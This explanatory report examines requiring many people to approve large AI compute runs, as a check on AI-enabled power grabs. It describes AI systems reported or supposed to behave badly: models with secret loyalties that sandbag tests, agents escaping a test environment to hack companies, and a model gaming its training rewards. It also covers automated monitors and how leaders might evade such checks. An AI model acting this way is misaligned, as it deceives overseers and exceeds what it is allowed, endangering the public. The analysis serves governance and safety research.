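# Requiring many people to agree before large AI computing runs, as a safeguard against power grabs

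## Why make large AI computing runs depend on many people?

Multi-party control of AI computing is a proposed safeguard against the misuse of advanced AI. It would require several independent people or bodies to agree before anyone could start or continue a very large AI computing job. One reason to want this is to prevent a power grab, in which one person or a small group, inside or outside government, illegitimately takes political control.

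The proposal is a form of compute governance, which uses control over processing power ("compute") to influence who builds AI and for what. Governments already do some of this when they restrict exports of advanced chips or pay for national computing centers. Joint approval is much less developed. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, lists it among the more speculative options and describes a "start switch" whose control would be shared among many actors through a cryptographic protocol.

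A looser version of the safeguard already exists by accident. People at many different organizations make the chips, run the data centers, rent out the machines and write the training code, and any of them might refuse to take part. Whether their ability to refuse is worth protecting depends on the older question of what rulers need other people for.

### Soldiers, officials and workers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. They can resign, leak, strike or disobey, so a ruler has to keep the cooperation of enough of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from this fact. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, similarly wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted by Mike Magee, that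 the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. The Decoder reported that he worried autonomous weapons would leave too few people with "fingers on the button."

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could end this dependence, and they describe three risk factors.

An AI workforce could be loyal only to one leader. AI soldiers would have whatever priorities their makers gave them, instead of a human soldier's conscience. In one scenario, a military in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first. The robots then follow illegal orders in some situations. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots went into service.

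AI systems could also hide whom they serve. In 2025 the authors thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would require so much technical work by people. Once AI systems do the research themselves, a chief executive could tell them to do this work, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A company or government might keep its most powerful systems from the public and most of its own staff for legitimate security reasons, while its leaders demand unrestricted use. They also strongly influence how the project divides its compute. At the extreme, one person could command millions of AI systems that surpass human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

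Forethought illustrates the combination of all three risk factors with a fictional official, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralized US government project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they make. Outside testers look for this loyalty but don't find it, the military deploys the resulting drones and tanks, and eventually his robots surround the White House. The story is not evidence of how likely such a coup is. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI far more advanced than what then existed, but that such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The story is useful for its order of events, in which replacing the human researchers first makes every later step easier.

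One safeguard against power grabs is to train AI models to refuse to help with them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. The article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* highlights a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This would help if it worked reliably. But Forethought points out that technical staff routinely retrain models for research, and that any such retraining could produce a version that ignores the written rules. The safeguard is therefore only as secure as the control over the model's training, which is a reason to want a second check outside the model. Forethought briefly suggests that projects using a lot of compute could need sign-off from more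 people.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed to draw images) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. A cluster is a large number of these chips networked to work on one job, usually in a data center with its own heavy-duty power and cooling.

The chips are used for training and inference. In a training run, a model learns from enormous amounts of data as the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Inference is the use of the finished model, and each answer or action takes further computation. One training run needs vastly more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference was already using most AI compute by 2024, according to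 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

Training and inference both matter for a power grab. Training determines what a model can do and whom it obeys. Inference is running the trained model, and a leader with a million loyal AI workers needs enough computing power to run them all.

The largest AI computing sites can now draw about as much power as a large city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in its November edition, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second, with about 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These capacity figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor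 of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The growth is clearer than the ranking, as Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why put the check on compute?

Someone trying to seize power with AI needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a safeguard could in principle apply to any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest to govern. They rate the four ingredients on four properties, using their own judgment rather than measurements.

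| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large computing clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's researchers find sites and estimate their size from satellite images, permits and company announcements. In *AI data centers*, they estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Sites that draw less than 100 megawatts are harder to find this way, and an owner might hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the building also doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

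Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by cutting its network connection or power. Ideas can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Anyone who has downloaded a paper or dataset can pass it on at almost no cost, whereas two people cannot use the same processing power at the same time.

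People can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, which makes it possible to set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies. There is no comparable unit for an engineer's talent.

The supply of compute is also concentrated. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. A check at either company could reach much of the industry without anyone having to monitor every user.

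These properties make a check feasible but far from sufficient. Some worrying models need little compute. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model that outperformed humans with roughly a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. A rule about large runs would miss a dangerous model that used so little compute. Such a rule fits the coup scenarios better, because the person attempting the coup wants to run a great many of the most capable systems available.

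The ability to deny access to compute serves whoever controls it. If a regulator can deny compute to a reckless company, a president who controls the regulator can deny it to rivals. Heim and colleagues warn that centralized control of compute could invite abuse by regulators, governments and companies. Controlling compute therefore doesn't by itself protect against tyranny, and could easily help bring it about. Requiring many people to agree is meant to prevent this by ensuring that no one person controls access alone.

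### Needing people and having to ask them

Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defense contract, after employees protested. As far as anyone knows, no rule gave those employees a vote. They had influence because Google did not want to lose their labor. Sastry and colleagues cite the episode as a case where AI workers limited what their employer could do. They also cite a 2019 survey in which a considerable number of AI researchers said they would probably take part in workplace activism over projects they objected to.

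People have this sort of influence because the organization cannot do the work without them, whether or not any rule gives them a say. A formal veto, by contrast, is a right to refuse that a rule, a contract or a technical lock gives to a named person or body. For example, Forethought proposes that contracts between governments and AI companies let each side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments.

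Practical dependence on people and a formal veto fail in different ways. Practical dependence ends when a machine can do the job. Nobody has to repeal a law or break a promise, and people may not notice when it happens. A formal veto remains on paper after automation, but if a leader can run the cluster without the veto holder, a refusal has no effect unless a court, a lock or another powerful party enforces it. When Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, it is in effect asking companies to give employees formal power before they lose their practical power.

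A technician, supplier or board member is a real check only if their consent is necessary, they are independent of the leader, and they know enough to refuse.

It is easy to overestimate how many people a large computing run depends on. If any one of fifty engineers can launch a run alone, it can go ahead even if the other forty-nine object, so a large workforce may not give anyone a veto.

An institution can remain in place after its members lose their independence. In episode 46 of AXRP, an interview podcast about risks from AI, Davidson describes how an elected leader can carry out an "executive coup" by dismantling the checks on his own office. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, who keep the formal powers of judges and lawmakers but don't use them against him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. A chief executive who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people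 who approve computing runs could fill those positions with loyalists in the same way.

Even people whose veto can't be overridden will probably approve a run if they don't know what it is for, and making sure they know may be the hardest requirement to meet. According to Heim and colleagues, data-center operators can see how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic flows through the cluster. Operators can often tell training from inference this way, because a model that serves customers needs constant traffic, but they can't tell from this data whom the new model will obey. Staff at the developer see more, but Forethought warns that leaders could conceal how capable their internal systems are, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests.

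### Many hands have helped usurpers before

An obvious objection is that every past dictator needed the help of thousands of people and got it. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without AI, and notes that some succeeded with just a few battalions.

On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a few people can carry out a coup if most others do nothing. Soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters try to influence those guesses. They seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the top officers together and declare that everyone in the room has already agreed, and nobody speaks up. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government,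 because it is dangerous for the rest to find out what their colleagues really think.

Technicians at a computing cluster who hear that the board, the government and their colleagues have all approved a run will most likely keep working.

The best argument for requiring many people is that it makes a power grab harder to carry out and to hide, even if they can't be counted on to refuse. Davidson notes that leaders who depend on human supporters have to offer them a plausible ideology, which rules out the most blatant power grabs. Leaders can also lose support later. In Ghana, he says, a military government became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one, partly because the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. Each person who must take part might also reveal the plan. Forethought argues that nobody today could build a private army unnoticed,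 because it would take so many people so long.

How much this safeguard helps depends on who is trying to seize power. Many potential usurpers may be opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but would not go to great lengths to get them. The extra effort and risk of exposure should deter them, but will do less against someone determined.

Requiring formal consent would also stop a plotter from benefiting from people's inaction. In Singh's account, the coup succeeds because bystanders stay silent. If a run cannot start until a set number of approvers say yes, an approver who is confused, undecided or unreachable holds it up, and the plotter has to obtain each signature. Approvers could still be afraid, and one who believes the leader will win anyway has the same reason for signing that Singh's officers had for keeping quiet.

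## Can a developer's own staff stop a run?

Many employees work on a large training run before it starts, and most of them could delay it or resign, but few, if any, have a recognized right to forbid it. Stopping is possible, since in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both halted large pieces of training after their models broke into other organizations' computers. As far as outsiders can tell, managers made the decision to stop and chose when to start again.

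### From the budget to the launch

Developers publish little about which employees hold which permissions, but a large run goes through roughly the same steps anywhere. Senior leaders divide the available chips among research teams, customers and the next big model. Researchers choose the data, engineers write the training code, and colleagues usually review changes before they enter the shared code. Someone then submits the run to a scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The scheduler checks whether the account has permission and enough quota, but not what the model is for. During the run, engineers watch for failed chips and signs that training is going wrong, and anyone with the right permission can stop the job.

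One person can act alone at several of these steps. A chief executive can move chips to a favored project by giving an order. A scheduler administrator may be able to launch a job or raise someone's quota. An administrator who can edit the approval settings can switch off a rule that requires a second person's approval. Forethought warns that senior people may already hold dangerous permissions or demand them, so it calls for security that works even against the most senior insiders.

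Both companies have recently cut back "standing" access, meaning permission that an account holds all the time instead of requesting it for each task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. This makes theft harder, but it doesn't require two people to act together. If each remaining account holder can still act alone, fewer people now hold the same power.

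Anthropic's staff check one part of a run, the environments used for reinforcement learning. Each environment consists of a task for the model to practice and a program that scores its work and rewards success. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, and staff had to re-certify every repaired environment before another run could use it. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

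Human review of training environments is a real check, although its purpose is to catch badly designed tasks. But people with the authority to stop something can still let it through. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### More signatures for bigger jobs

In an appendix about AI systems that can do AI research, Forethought makes a proposal for compute-heavy projects. Legitimate and illegitimate research can look identical. For example, a scientist who studies how to detect secret loyalties may need to train a model that has one. A flat ban would stop useful work, so Forethought suggests allowing this kind of research but logging it, then comparing the logs with the official duties of whoever did it. Alternatively, developers could train their AI systems that do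 research to refuse such work until several people explicitly approve it.

Projects that use a lot of compute would need more approvals and closer review. The reasoning is that a large run is more likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards, or one with a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect.

Approvers also need reliable information about the run. Forethought recommends separation of duties, dividing model development among teams so that a plotter would need help at each stage. Several people would review all the code. After training, staff would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several places. Anyone could then check that the model being deployed is the one the testers examined.

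The company would also keep records of who uses AI systems, for what and with how much compute, and share them with trusted outsiders. Anthropic has published a very coarse version of such a record. It reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This suggests that a developer can sort its compute use by purpose, but an approver would need a breakdown by person and job to catch a hidden project.

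Forethought gives no numbers for its sign-off rule. Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips and adopts these invented tiers:

| Share of the cluster | Chips | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Fewer than 1,000 | One colleague from outside the project |
| 1% to 10% | 1,000 to 10,000 | Three people, from research, security and safety |
| Over 10% | More than 10,000 | The same three, plus an outside evaluator and a board member who is not an executive |

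A researcher who wants to try an idea on 500 chips can ask a colleague and start the same day, but a chief executive who wants 40,000 chips for a private project has to persuade five people, including two who don't work for him.

The obvious way around the rule is to split the job. Ten jobs of 900 chips each would together use 9% of the cluster, but each would need only one approval. A job could also use fewer chips for longer, since 1,000 chips running for 100 days do as much work as the whole cluster does in a day. So the developer would have to add up the chip-days each project uses, including jobs that different employees submit for it.

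Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could slow research, and expects that companies under pressure will be more likely to keep the efficient ones. Tiers reduce this problem because most of the delay would fall on a few very large jobs. The harder problem is that the three internal approvers work for the same employer, who can promote or dismiss them.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

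In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. That run restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

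Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing. It paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests, and most of the RL work had resumed by August 31. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* pointed out that neither company stopped all its training.

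Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. The companies' own accounts use "we" throughout and don't name the person or committee that decided. Staff may well have argued for the pauses, but nothing in these accounts suggests that an employee who thought August 28 was too early could have kept the big run on hold.

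A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The revised policy includes a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

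OpenAI's new alarm procedure comes closer to giving staff a veto. Automated detectors monitor the most capable models during training and testing. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good way to address the problem of bystanders staying silent, because the teams are expected to pause when in doubt, and nobody has to prove that something is wrong.

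OpenAI's arrangement would do much less against a power grab. The detectors flag things such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the chief executive orders a run that makes the next model loyal to him, the run is authorized and may not set off an alarm. OpenAI also doesn't say whether an executive can overrule the teams.

Such a procedure also depends on who holds the safety jobs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams there, had both left by mid-August. People leave jobs for many reasons, but the company's leaders normally choose their successors.

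### A letter and a revolt

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A saved copy of the first day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones.

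The letter was a large display of concern, but the signers didn't threaten to withhold their work. They didn't ask for a pause either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed. Chief executives and chief scientists also signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, so the letter isn't evidence of what staff would do against their leaders' wishes. Almost a quarter of the first signers withheld their names even though some of their own bosses had endorsed the statement, which suggests that some staff might hesitate to oppose their leaders openly.

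Staff at an AI company have used their full leverage at least once, to bring back a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

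The dispute was about control of a company, and the employees had understandable reasons to object. The board had explained itself poorly, and many of them held equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed. Still, the episode counts against the hope that staff will restrain their leaders, because the employees had enough practical power to defeat a formal check on the chief executive. Staff who admire a leader, or whose wealth depends on his success, may use that power for him again. The top tier of an approval scheme therefore needs people from outside the company.

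### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could matter. Outside testers have often seen a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. By then the developer may have been using it internally for months, and a model with hidden aims could already have tampered with its successor. Apollo sells AI monitoring and wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the timing argument holds regardless, because someone who sees a model only after training can't object to the training run.

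Anthropic has done more to carry out the pledge. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a voluntary White House accord.

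These evaluators can give approvers information they would otherwise lack, but examining a run does not give them a vote on it. Anthropic describes their role as sharing evidence and conclusions about risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek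 approval over whole reports.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an outsider about a suspicious run.

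### When AI does the research

AI is taking over some of the work that gives staff their leverage. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was less than 1% in February. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

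An engineer who has to write suspicious code can refuse or tell someone. If an agent writes it, the supervisor can still object, but has to notice the problem among far more work than anyone could read. At Anthropic, automated monitors do most of the watching. They screened more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. Whoever configures the monitors therefore has great influence over what the remaining staff find out.

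The 26% figure needs caution because Anthropic compiled it from its own records, including Slack messages, and because a share of tasks is a poor measure of who holds power. Claude could lead most of the coding while people still decide which large runs to launch, and one executive could approve every run at a company where people do most of the work.

As a partial outside check, METR analyzed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's best guess was that AI assistance explained much of this change. METR cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic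 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic therefore still needs its researchers for now.

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This gives the reviewers some power, because work piles up without them. It also gives the company a strong reason to automate their work, and it already uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code.

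Six months of figures from one company aren't enough to predict when the researchers will lose their leverage. Forethought proposes keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI can do all of it. That would preserve some human control, but the teams could be very small. In one future that Anthropic considers plausible, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. With so few positions to fill, a chief executive could give all of them to people loyal to him.

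## Can data-center workers refuse, and will they still be needed?

A developer that no longer needed human researchers would still need a data center with enough power and cooling to run its chips. A few hundred people can operate one of the largest AI sites. If they all walked out, the chips would probably keep computing for days, so a walkout could hurt a long training run but would do little to stop a quick coup.

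### Who has to be in the building

Electricity from the grid or on-site generators passes through transformers, switches and backup batteries to reach the chips. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, which pumps, pipes and chillers carry away. Somebody has to be there to replace a breaker or repair a leak. Technicians also swap failed servers and cables, and guards control who gets in.

Other work doesn't require anyone in the building. Software adjusts pumps and fans, raises alarms and moves jobs off faulty machines. Administrators can restart a server or reconfigure the network from another city. A cloud provider, which rents computing to others, can also shut out a customer remotely.

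Ascierto, Brown and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The people challenge* that the number of full-time jobs needed to design, build and run the whole industry's data centers would rise from about 2.0 million in 2019 to nearly 2.3 million in 2025. They wrote for Uptime Institute, a company that advises data centers on reliability. They assumed that most sites larger than 5,000 square feet need some staff day and night, including guards, facility engineers, mechanics, cooling technicians and people who watch the control systems, though some of them can be on call at home.

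Remote work in data centers is still uncommon but growing. IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* cites figures from the labor-data firm Lightcast showing that about 11% of job postings for data-center technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6% the year before.

### A few hundred people per gigawatt

The best staffing figure for a large AI site comes from Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, because it counts people already at work. Nearly 550 full-time employees were supporting Microsoft's first building there on site when the company announced that it was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). The site initially needed 400 megawatts of power, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*.

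Figures for other sites are forecasts from people who want the public to welcome those sites. Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site it is developing with OpenAI (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*). Meta's Hyperion site would also have about 1,000 operating jobs, but with 5 gigawatts of computing hardware (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*).

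The table compares the sites by total power, including cooling, which is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The Abilene figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 824 megawatts of hardware in November 2026. The last column shows how many people would be on duty at a 1-gigawatt site if everyone worked in rotating shifts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for sickness and holidays.

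| Site | Operating staff | Total power | Staff per megawatt | Staff for 1 gigawatt | On duty at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, first building | 550, counted | 400 MW | 1.4 | 1,400 | 280 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000, forecast | 1,070 MW | 0.9 | 930 | 190 |
| Hyperion | 1,000, forecast | 6,500 MW | 0.15 | 150 | 30 |

The range is wide partly because larger sites need fewer people per megawatt, but the forecasts may also count different things. Microsoft (2025) projected about 500 people, including contractors, at its first Wisconsin building, whereas its later count mentions only full-time employees. Abilene's staff figure is for the finished site, but its power figure is for the site as it stands. The night crew at any site would be smaller than the last column suggests, since managers and many engineers work only during the day.

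The number of jobs a developer promises a town can be much lower still. At one Abilene site, the guaranteed minimum was 57 jobs, although a developer expected more than 100, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). These guarantees cover local employment and don't give employees any say over what the computers do.

Building a site takes far more people than running it. Nearly 10,000 construction workers helped build Mount Pleasant's first building over two years, about 18 for every employee there now. Oracle counts 9,000 construction jobs at Abilene, and Louisiana expects 7,500 at Hyperion's peak. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* argues that growing public opposition to AI puts the construction unions in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profits. Construction workers could seriously delay a leader who still needs more compute,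 but they have no leverage over a finished cluster because their work there is done.

### A walkout, hour by hour

Suppose that every technician, electrician and guard leaves a site in the middle of a training run on 100,000 chips.

Something in a cluster of this size will probably break within the first hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets chips exchange data, calculates that even if each link between a server and a network switch lasted five years on average, the first failure would come in less than half an hour. In ordinary training the chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all.

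A large training run can recover from most failures without a technician. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Meta. Software finds the faulty server, replaces it with a spare and reloads the last saved copy of the model. With 100,000 GPUs, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes. All the GPUs wait during each recovery, which takes up to 10 minutes and can leave only 44% of the time for useful work. The team's new method splits the GPUs into groups, so that the healthy groups can carry on while the damaged one restarts. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%.

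By the end of the first shift, the run would have had about 30 failures. Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff* (2024) found that shifts typically last 8 to 10 hours and that employers often extend them. In a walkout, no staff would be there to work longer, so managers would have to watch the alarms themselves.

Past runs suggest that training could continue for a while without data-center workers. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for a newer job on about 32,000 chips. ByteRobust, another system that keeps training running through failures, achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 chips,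 despite more than 44,000 detected failures.

These results don't quite answer the question, because technicians were presumably repairing machines throughout. The answer over days and weeks depends on how quickly the number of working chips falls when nobody repairs them.

The table gives two rough estimates for the 100,000-chip run. The high estimate uses Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes and assumes that each failure permanently removes an eight-chip server. The low estimate uses the 2% to 5% monthly hardware failure rate that IBM reported for its own AI clusters, as cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

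| Time without repairs | Failures, at one every 18 minutes | Chips lost, high estimate | Chips lost, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 27 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 day | 80 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 1 week | 560 | 4.5% | 0.5% to 1.2% |
| 30 days | 2,400 | 19% | 2% to 5% |

The high estimate is almost certainly too high, because a reboot fixes some faults and others come from software. Meta's 32,000-chip job also had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, the 100,000-chip run would lose about 7% of its chips in a month, even if none of the interrupted servers returned to service.

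A month-long strike by the people who replace hardware might put a twentieth of the cluster out of service. An owner who expected a strike could prepare without robots, simply by buying spare chips in advance. Ascierto and colleagues describe how large cloud companies already let some equipment "fail in place", leaving broken machines where they are and dealing with them later.

Some faults need people to investigate them. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, and engineers spent several hours to several days tracing them to seven machines. But they did much of this work with software, which people can use from elsewhere. On-site staff and other operators also notice trouble before a machine fails. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed a cluster of 504 chips for 55 days, during which operators took some machines out of service as a precaution. Without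 this judgment, more half-broken machines would stay in the run and slow it down.

A walkout would disrupt inference less than training. A company usually serves a model by running many separate copies, so a failed server stops one copy while the others keep working. A leader who has already trained a loyal model therefore has less to fear from a walkout than one who is still training it.

### Power and cooling could end it sooner

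A power or cooling failure could stop every chip at once, and software can't replace a burned-out breaker.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 47% of operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years. Power was the main cause of the most recent outage for 56% of operators, though only 85 answered that question. If outages happen at a constant rate, 47% over three years is about 0.4% in any week. If a site without staff were ten times as likely to fail, its chance of an outage would still be only about 4% in a week and 16% in a month. The factor of ten is a guess, and the survey mostly covers ordinary data centers.

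AI sites are harder on their equipment. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and nearly all considered the physical stress evident. During training, hundreds of thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, which can make a site's power use jump within a fraction of a second. Batteries installed to absorb these swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. An unnamed source said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. Another, who helps finance data centers, said that some of these centers were running only about 80% of the time.

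Several of Malik's named sources sell equipment that would fix the problem, so they have a reason to emphasize it. But if batteries at a site do wear out in weeks, a month without electricians could stop a training run that would have survived the loss of a few thousand chips. A site with its own turbines depends on its staff even more. The owner can reduce the strain by having idle chips do pointless calculations, which keeps power use steady but wastes electricity.

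Data-center staff would probably have the most leverage after an outage, because somebody has to inspect the damage, check the pipes and reconnect the high-voltage equipment before the chips can start again. They can delay the owner immediately by refusing to do this work, whereas a walkout at a running site wouldn't stop the computing until something went wrong.

Even if workers walk out, the owner might move the work to another site. A walkout is most likely to matter if it spreads to several sites during a run with weeks left. If a coup takes only a weekend, employees would have to switch the machines off before leaving, which is a much more drastic step than walking out.

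### How close are empty data centers?

In 2018 Google announced that AI was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centers, though human operators could take over at any time. The same year, Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel container and sank it off Scotland for two years, where nobody could reach them. Microsoft reported that these servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. This shows that ordinary servers can run unattended for a long time, but the container held a tiny fraction of the hardware at a modern AI site and drew its power from the shore.

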